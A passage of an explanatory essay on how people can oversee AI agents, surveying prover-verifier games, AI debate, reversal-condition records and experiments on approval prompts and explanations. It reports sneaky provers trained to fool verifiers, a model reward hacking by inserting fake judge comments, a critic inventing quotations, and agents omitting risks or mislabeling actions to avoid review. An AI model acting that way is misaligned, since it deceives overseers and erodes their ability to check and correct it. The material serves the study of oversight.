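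The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. An early wrong solution rambled about why a boy called Alex had no real reason to sell lemonade. A later one was for a problem about two flatmates with 1,150 square feet to paint, where a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. It set out every step neatly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concluded that the flatmates needed four gallons instead of three and would pay $100 each instead of $75.

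The verifier also improved. To test it, the researchers trained new sneaky provers whose only task was to fool it, and these generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none of them could fool a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round. The game worked poorly when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover or the same size as it.

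People took no part in this training, but it helped them too. The researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they found these solutions as easy to judge as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. This is the most encouraging result for overseers, because training against a small model costs much less than training against a person.

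In a pilot study, ten people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from later rounds of training. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. If the result is right, the training that makes honest solutions clearer also produces a system better at deceiving people.

### The legibility tax

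Training for checkability reduced accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover scored about 60% on the grade-school problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

Checkable answers may be worth the loss in accuracy. If nobody can check the 80% model's answers, a person who accepts them all will be wrong one time in five. A verifier who could judge the 60% model's answers perfectly would accept no wrong answers, but she would have no usable answer to two problems in five. An overseer might prefer the 60% model if she can safely reject answers, but might not if she needs an answer every time.

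Kim and Lee try to make answers checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. A prover trained with a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3%.

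These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A translator that must keep the solver's answer will almost automatically match the solver's accuracy, and this one kept the answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test the harder question of whether people can check the translations. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. They also suggest that the ordinary prover may have done so badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

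A translation also doesn't have to reflect how the solver reached its answer. That doesn't matter if the overseer only wants to know whether the answer is right. But if the water company's agent had met the lead limit by flushing the sampled taps, a translator could write a clear, checkable argument that the samples would pass without mentioning the flushing.

More recent models show some of the same tension between accuracy and legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the opening parts of stronger models' reasoning and measured how often they could then finish the problem. Across 12 openly available models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th for helpfulness, but the model that ranked first was also among the most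 accurate, so a model can be both accurate and legible, at least to other AI models.

### Debate

In the prover-verifier game, the verifier has to find any flaw by itself. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method in which a second AI system, as capable as the first, helps expose flaws. The two systems argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker model picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

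*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to one step that uses a code library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

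According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the original paper also showed mathematically that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge has only a reasonable amount of time. For example, if two debaters disagree about whether the first player can force a win in a board game, they can play it, and the judge only has to look at the final position, not the other lines of play. This works because if a forced win exists, the debater who says so can win against any reply.

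This works only if both debaters play perfectly. A debater who is right but cannot find the winning moves will lose.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes described a serious form of this problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can find it in a reasonable time.

Suppose one debater claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor between 2 and 30, none between 31 and 60, and none between 61 and 89. Her opponent can attack the last claim by pointing out that 83 is a factor. But if the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, no known method can find either prime quickly. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without revealing a factor. The opponent therefore knows that one of her claims is false, but he can only guess which. If he guesses wrong,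 the judge sees his attack fail.

The debaters could avoid this by writing out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, but then debate would lose its main advantage of showing the judge only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the opponent's task. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right.

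Suppose Alice's argument consists of ten claims, and exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that the argument fails and still give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate was only ten percentage points too low. She therefore gains little, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can match a dishonest Alice on average without much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every smaller claim she raises and her argument is stable, which roughly means that small doubts about its claims don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a majority of the rest would still support it even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless. But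 an argument that needs all ten steps to be true can fail even when each step is 90% likely.

The protocol therefore rejects some true claims. Alice could lose with her argument about factors even if her number were prime, because Bob cannot tell the true version from the false one. She would have to find a more stable argument.

The guarantee also has practical limits. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims Alice offers at once. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also assumes that the final human judgment is correct. A July 2026 version fixes an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft.

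### How well people judge debates

Until 2024, experiments on debate had mixed results, and the clearest successes came when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Newer studies have tested people on subjects where they may start out with false beliefs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. After reading a debate between two AI systems and questioning them, people were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. When a single AI adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

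That comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it was designed to be wrong about half the time. The study's figures imply that people were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right about 70% of the time, they would have done as well as they did with the debate. Many agents are more reliable than that on routine work. But an overseer is needed mainly when the agent is wrong, and in those cases people with a single adviser did worse than they would have by guessing.

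Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no real difference. The improvement is probably real, but people started below chance and did not end far above it. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in eleven. If overseers judged an equal mix of harmless and harmful proposals with 57.6% accuracy, their content-sensitivity would be 2 × 0.576 − 1, or about 0.15. At Rahman and colleagues' 70.1%, it would be 0.40.

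Accuracy rose to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. When AI models acted as judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

People can also fall for rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers kept only debates whose tricks swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. But a system trained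 to win debates might discover better tricks than those the researchers wrote for the study.

People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. This difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order. There were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier.

### Training with debate

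Debate was originally meant to train AI systems, and a system in training has thousands of chances to learn what sways its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using math problems and a weaker AI judge. They first trained a model alone, rewarding it whenever the judge accepted its answer. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

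The researchers then added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more than the peak being higher, because developers who lack an answer key would not know when to stop training without the critic.

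Without a word limit, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Even with a limit, it rarely conceded by the end of training, although its instructions in some runs were to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. An overseer working with such a critic would hear an objection to nearly every proposal, so she could learn only from objections she could check.

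### What an overseer could learn from a debate

Debate could help the water company's manager learn facts that the agent leaves out. If the agent didn't mention the simulation of lead in one street, an opposing system with access to the same records would gain by telling her about it. She could then have someone look at the file and test the water in that street.

If the opponent raised no convincing objection, she would have some reason to believe the claim about lead. She still would not understand the chemistry or know what the schedule would do in a drought. Her reason would be stronger if the opponent was good at finding real flaws and independent of the agent.

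Nobody has yet shown that either method works well on questions like hers. Kirchner and colleagues' training needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. Debate training does not need the answers, and Kenton and colleagues used them only to measure the results. They consider the most critical open question to be whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers, where they warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that merely sound plausible. COVID-19 claims and detective stories are less clear-cut than math, but researchers could score people's verdicts on them only because they already had the answers.

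## Choosing the few claims on which a decision turns

The water company's agent could support its schedule with 200 statements about pumps, pipes and chemicals. Even if each were easy to check, the manager would get through only a handful in half an hour. She should spend that time on the decisive claims, the ones that would lead her to reject the schedule if they were false.

### Finding the decisive claims

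She can take each claim in turn, suppose it is false, and ask whether she would still approve. For a number, she also has to ask how far off it would need to be to change her answer, since the saving is unlikely to be exactly 8%. She would still approve if it were 6%, so the exact saving isn't decisive, but she would refuse if there were no saving. She would also accept a 1 in 40 chance of low pressure instead of 1 in 50, but not 1 in 5. She would refuse if the lead level were at all over the legal limit. The promise that the company can restore the old schedule within two hours is also decisive, because she would not put the network on an untried schedule without a way to reverse the change.

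Some decisive claims don't need a check. The schedule would fail if the pumps had no electricity, but nobody doubts that they have it. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar has planners look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan depends on them) and "vulnerable" (something could plausibly break them). Testing claims one at a time can miss small risks that add up, like the ten possible burst mains, so the approver should also test the combined risk.

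A program can do this sorting if someone has written down the rule for the decision. In an example from *EIO-Agents* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI agents recommended blocking an agent's release. It listed three decisive conditions, including a proven critical breach, and 11 others that contributed but did not change the verdict. The manager has no written rule, so she has to work out for herself what would make her refuse.

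### How reversibility reduces the checking

If the company can go back to the old schedule, the manager can let the first weeks of operation test some of the claims. She would want someone to check the demand forecast and the level of the hillside tank before she approved a change that couldn't be reversed, but in this case she can rely on the hillside pressure gauge to reveal a mistake in either.

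In the earlier example, a gain of 1 and a loss of 99 meant she had to be more than 99% sure before approving. If going back early cuts the loss to 4, she only has to be more than 80% sure.

Reversibility helps only with harm that someone notices early and that stops when the old schedule returns. Lead in the water meets neither condition, so reversibility saves the manager most of the checking on pressure and cost, but very little on lead. She should check the two-hour promise first, because she relies on it when she skips the other checks.

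*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar rule in an experiment in a simulated back office. An AI supervisor can intervene only before actions that the agent cannot undo, and only once per run. It loses marks for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. In real use, someone other than the agent should decide which actions count as irreversible, or the agent could avoid review by mislabeling them.

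### Why random checks are weak

The manager could instead pick claims at random. Suppose 5% of the agent's claims are false and she checks 20. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on a true claim, so the chance that she finds nothing wrong is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

She would need 59 checks to bring this below 5%. If only one claim in 200 is false, it could be the one about lead. She would have a 10% chance of finding it with 20 checks, and would need 190 checks for a 95% chance.

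Checking a random sample of an agent's claims gives a reasonable estimate of how often the agent is wrong, which helps people calibrate their trust in it. It works poorly for approving a particular decision, because a claim about lead is no more likely to be checked than one about the color of a valve.

A single error can ruin an argument in which everything else is correct. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, a review article, mentions the well-known "proofs" that 1 = 2. One version goes like this:

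1. Let a = b, where neither is zero.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b²: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this gives 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

Only step 5 is wrong, because a − b is zero. Someone who checked one step at random would probably miss it.

### Proofs in which any error shows

Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem. In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora imagines a mathematician with a proof several thousand pages long. A computer can rewrite the proof so that a verifier needs to read only 300 randomly chosen bits. A correct proof always passes, while an incorrect one passes with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

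The rewriting adds redundancy, much as error-correcting codes do. Suppose the proof is a list of three bits. Instead of the list, the prover writes a table with one entry for each of the eight possible selections of positions, including the empty one. Each entry records whether the selected bits add up to an odd or an even number. Changing one bit of the list changes four of the eight entries, because half of the selections include that position. Any two different lists of the same length, however long, produce tables that differ in half of their entries, so checking one random entry has a 50% chance of telling them apart.

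A dishonest prover could fill the table with entries that don't come from any list. To catch this, the verifier picks two selections at random and looks up both entries, along with the entry for the positions that appear in exactly one of the two selections. If the table comes from a list, the first two entries determine the third. If the prover would have to change a fraction δ of the table to make it match a list, the table fails this check with probability at least δ/2. Further algebra lets the verifier test whether the hidden list proves the theorem. The table in this example doubles in length with each extra bit in the list, but better encodings keep the rewritten proof to a manageable size.

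An agent's report has no such redundancy, so its sentence about the pipes in one street can be false while every other sentence is true. Arora points out that the rewriting requires a proof in a formal system of axioms, and nobody can derive what lies under a street from axioms.

Some ordinary records have this property to a small degree. The water entering a network must equal the water leaving it plus any change in the amount stored in its tanks, so one wrong flow figure keeps the totals from matching. But the lead level has no such relation to the manager's other figures.

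### Who picks the claims

Someone therefore has to choose what to check, and a successful check can be weaker evidence when the agent chooses. Suppose a proposal is sound only if two facts are both favorable, each is independently favorable half the time, and the manager can check only one. If she picks a fact and it is favorable, the proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of being sound. If the agent picks, it can show her a favorable fact whenever there is at least one, which happens in three cases out of four. Both facts are favorable in only one of those three cases, so the proposal's chance of being sound is only 1 in 3.

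Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study this kind of problem in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. A speaker knows two facts that bear on a request, and the listener can check at most one of them. The speaker may send a message, but the listener's rule determines which fact the listener checks. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that make the right answer most likely.

The water agent might choose four true claims but fail to disclose that it knows the new dosing loosens lead on one street. The manager could check all four claims without discovering the omission.

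She could prevent some omissions by specifying in advance which claims a proposal must include. For example, the company might require every dosing proposal to state the highest simulated lead level at any tap, including taps it never samples. But she cannot ask about a risk that has not occurred to her. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders had forgotten they were making.

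Listing assumptions may also help less than it seems to. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used a display listing a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

An independent party could choose the claims instead. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight AI models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. Each model read the session up to that point and had to say which decision the user should verify. The best average score for matching the right decision was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. When three of the models read the raw record, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in about 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest, where an overseer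 most needs help. The test included only decisions that a user noticed, so the models might do worse on the rest.

The agent did the work, so it may be the best source on what its recommendation depends on. The manager could require it to state its reversal condition, meaning what would have changed the recommendation. This makes selective reporting harder, because a list of favorable facts would not meet that requirement.

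Language models have answered this question badly. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict, for example, whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then to say how the details would need to differ for the opposite prediction. On the income questions, 97% of their answers reversed the prediction, but usually by changing far more than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, only 36% of the answers reversed it.

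A water agent with the same weakness might say it would have rejected the schedule if lead had reached ten times the limit, which is true but useless. Or it might give a precise level that would not have changed its recommendation. The models studied date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, although the more capable models in the study had no clear advantage.

### A record that someone can test

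Lumbroso, whose October 2026 paper defined the rubber stamp as approval that ignores content, proposes a way to check stated reversal conditions. Each important choice comes with a five-part record: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence and its grounds, and the reversal condition, which Lumbroso calls the "falsifier".

His worked example is about keeping people logged in to a phone app. The app can use tokens, pieces of data that show that a user has already logged in. The options are:

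- A: short-lived tokens that the app keeps renewing;
- B: long-lived tokens;
- C: a session that the server stores and checks at every request.

The recommendation in the record is A, because tokens suit phone apps, a thief could use a stolen long-lived token for longer, and C fits a phone app poorly. Confidence is only medium-high because the team has not yet built the system that renews tokens and detects stolen ones. According to the falsifier, C would be better if a security review required the company to be able to cut off a user from the very next request, which A cannot do, or if there were a decision to replace the phone app with a website.

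Lumbroso's reconstruction test has two parts. First, a second reader, who may be a person or a model, sees only this record and predicts what would happen if the circumstances changed:

| Change | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A security review requires cut-off at the next request | Switch to C |
| The company adds a website alongside the phone app | Reopen the choice |
| The team has built the token system before | Keep A, with more confidence |
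| The app gets a new color scheme | Keep A |

Then a tester gives the original task to the same version of the model twice, once unchanged and once with the new circumstance, and withholds the record both times. The tester compares the two answers with the reader's prediction.

If the model keeps A despite the security review, the falsifier may have had no bearing on its choice, or the model may have repaired A by adding the missing check. If the model drops A because of the color scheme, either the record omits something that affects the choice or the model's choices are unstable. Lumbroso treats a mismatch as a reason to investigate.

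People and agents easily fill in the last part of the record, the falsifier, wrongly. It should state what would reverse the choice, but when Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers from his own working records, all ten instead gave the consequence of being wrong, such as a week of extra work.

A more serious objection is that an agent can fill in all five parts with whatever will get its action approved. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, calls an agent's rationale the most detailed account of its decision but the least reliable. In one of its examples, a broker confirms how many shares were traded, but the only evidence of the reason for the trade is the agent's own statement.

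Lumbroso accepts that an agent could game the first part of the test by giving plausible reasons. But he argues that a specific falsifier commits the agent to a prediction, which the second part can show to be wrong. The tester picks the changes after the agent has written the record, so the agent cannot prepare for them.

This test is good at catching invented conditions but less good at catching missing ones. If the record leaves out the street with unusual pipes, the test will reveal the gap only if someone thinks to vary the pipes. Choosing what to vary therefore raises the selection problem again, and an engineer who knows the network should make that choice, not the agent.

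Lumbroso gives examples but no controlled evidence. Three of his cases come from his own work with AI systems, and he concedes that a skilled person with a capable model might have done as well without the method. He has not run the reconstruction test on any case, including the login example.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a trial in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked AI models to predict how each of 18 other models would answer a slightly changed version of a question it had already answered, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers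 swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

The real reversal condition can be something few people would think to list, such as the names of variables in code. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that misread what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

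The two studies disagree about whether a model is the best source for its own reversal conditions. Mayne and Kang's team found that models' own explanations were more useful than those of outside models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of such changes, and found that a model predicted its own behavior no better than another model trained on the same data did. If the second result holds for agents, an independent model could write the reversal conditions about as well as the agent, and would have less incentive to make the proposal look good.

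Even a record that passes the test shows only what the agent's choice depends on. If the water agent truthfully reports that it would have kept the old schedule had the simulated lead level exceeded the limit, the manager knows to measure lead but still doesn't know whether the simulated level is correct.

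## What experiments show about explanations, evidence and approval

Most approval prompts contain nothing like Lumbroso's five-part record. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested how people's decisions change when a prompt shows them more. Eighty unpaid volunteers reviewed requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and decided on 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

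Half of the requests were harmless, and the other half would have broken a restriction that the user had set at the start. In two thirds of these unsafe cases, the request looked acceptable by itself, and the problem was visible only in the agent's earlier steps. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved person a file that contained data the user had said to keep private.

The interfaces showed progressively more:

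- a plain prompt gave a short description of the action;
- the second interface added the exact arguments, such as which file would go to whom;
- the third added the user's original restriction and a full log of what the agent had done, in order of time;
- the fourth held the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence in a sentence or two.

The consequence statement covered what the action would do but not whether the action broke the restriction. The fourth column gives content-sensitivity, the gap between the two approval rates.

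| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Content-sensitivity | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.367 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.467 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.550 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Linked statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.617 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two interfaces may be equally effective. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the linked statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked statement reduced approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The interval for the difference in comprehension also includes zero. People decided about five seconds faster with the linked statement,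 and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

The improvement from the plain prompt to the log is much larger, at 22.5 points. But the first two interfaces did not show the user's restriction, so some of this gain may have come from telling reviewers what the rule was. A user who set the restriction an hour ago already knows it and might gain less from the log.

Having so many unsafe requests probably also kept people alert. If only 1 request in 100 were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, people using the linked statement would approve 24 unsafe requests in every 10,000, compared with 55 for the plain prompt. They would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests, or about 19 for each additional unsafe one they stopped. Those extra refusals might be acceptable if the unsafe actions would leak customer data, but not if they would only misplace a file.

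### Whether comprehension or cheaper checking did the work

Comprehension and content-sensitivity rose together at every step, but the researchers never varied comprehension by itself, so this doesn't show that approval should rest on understanding. Faster checking could explain both results, because a reviewer who can quickly find the event that matters will answer more comprehension questions correctly and refuse more unsafe requests.

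Reviewers may also have just believed the consequence statement, which worked as well as checking it because the statement was always correct in this study. Their approval would then have rested on trust in the program that recorded the agent's actions, not on trust in the agent. Hossain and colleagues propose a follow-up with deliberately wrong statements. Reviewers would catch at least some of these if they checked the evidence, but none if they relied on the statements.

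Linking the events should have helped most with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each interface. The sample is too small to settle whether linking was what helped, but the result doesn't support that idea.

The recording program may be better at this than people. In a separate test on scripted cases, Hossain and colleagues had it compare actions with the written restriction and block any it judged a violation or could not assess. It would have let through 113 of 120 harmless actions and 7 of 120 unsafe ones, a content-sensitivity of 0.883. However, these cases differ from those the volunteers saw. The program also needs complete records, and when part of the record was missing, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Finally, it needs a written restriction, and nobody has written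 one for many of the decisions overseers make.

### Explanations that increase agreement

The consequence statements came from a record that the agent did not write, so they are a different kind of evidence from an explanation given by the system whose advice is in question. Hossain and colleagues cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, a 2021 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, among earlier work suggesting that explanations can make people rely too much on AI unless they also make checking easier.

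*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI explanations on 623 people with no medical training. Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They did this with and without advice from an AI system, which was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar pictures or an explanation from a language model.

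| Advice | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The language model's explanations made people agree with the AI more often in both cases. Because the AI was usually right, people who saw these explanations still gained more overall (7.7 points) than people who saw only the answer (4.8 points). If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the explanations come out ahead when

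4.8p > 6.5(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 58%. So explaining the advice can improve average accuracy while making people worse at catching mistakes, which is what an overseer is for.

The loss when the AI was wrong may have been bigger because people had more right answers to lose, rather than because they found wrong explanations more convincing. People started out right about 70% of the time. If that was true both for photographs the AI got right and for those it got wrong, right advice could correct about 30% of their answers, and wrong advice could make about 70% wrong. The explanations would then have changed about 45% of the answers that could switch when the AI was right, and only about 30% when it was wrong. People were probably not following the advice blindly, but they could not tell good advice from bad nearly well enough.

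The researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin condition in each photograph. Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, with or without an explanation, which the researchers attribute to the doctors' expertise. But without help the doctors put the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The comparison with medical students is better evidence that expertise protects people, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more.

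In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu suggests that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation itself as evidence. The water company's manager would be more like the expert when she reads about the hillside tank, and more like the less experienced person when she reads about lead.

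Whether doctors made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's advice also seemed to matter. The share who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher among doctors who saw the advice and its explanation first than among those who diagnosed first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, but an overseer who first writes down what she expects can at least compare it with what the agent proposes.

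Explanations sometimes help experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone. With explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. In Xu and colleagues' study, doctors were no more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. Explanations may therefore help people who know the subject calibrate their trust in AI.

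### Written reasons for rejecting proposals

A layperson can do little to check an explanation of a mole, but the 228 people in Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) could go back to the proposals they were judging. They screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

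People made better decisions with AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice included written reasons. Adding reasons made people follow the advice more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that AI recommendations improved evaluators' decisions when given alone but not when given with reasons. Evaluators who saw the reasons became especially likely to follow advice to reject proposals, including ones that an expert panel would have kept. The researchers think the evaluators were reading the reasons instead of checking the proposals.

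Most of the influence seems to have come from the recommendation itself. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without written reasons, compared with 54% for people who never saw its advice. The expert panel is also an imperfect standard for ideas at such an early stage. The extra influence was mainly toward rejection, whereas an agent asking for approval would be arguing for acceptance. The experiment is better evidence that people may rely on reasons instead of checking than that reasons make them approve too much.

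Ruth Cohen and colleagues have already softened a similar conclusion from their own experiments, which are described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). They first reported a "Persuasion Paradox". People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5% after seeing only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. In August the researchers changed the title of their paper and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

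### Finding errors faster without finding more

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, tested a display that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used both this display and a standard one to judge whether the agent's answers were correct.

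When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 (72.9%) with the standard one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra right judgments came from accepting more of the correct answers.

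When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, but there is a plausible reason for it. The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, so if the agent was wrong about a requirement, the display was wrong too. The display helped people navigate the agent's claims but did not verify them. Participants could, however, check the claims independently on the web.

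Looking things up doesn't always help, though. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A check protects an overseer only if a false claim is likely to fail it. The manager could find plenty of articles about phosphate and lead that fit the agent's explanation, but a water sample could prove the agent wrong.

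Confidence also rose as accuracy fell in the experiments on people's willingness to say "I don't know". Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The advice was usually wrong, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

### Giving the agent's reasons as one's own

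Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, give a reason to doubt that an overseer who can explain her decision understands it. They had 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analyze data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists did not know about the coin flips.

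On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Changing the agent's preference changed the chance of choosing a given option by an estimated 72 percentage points. Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

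These people could give respectable reasons for their decisions, but many of them would have made the opposite decision, and given different reasons for it, if the random assignment had gone the other way. Asking an overseer to justify an approval is therefore a poor test of whether she reached it by her own understanding. The question of what would have changed her mind is harder to answer by repeating what the agent said, unless the agent has supplied that answer too.

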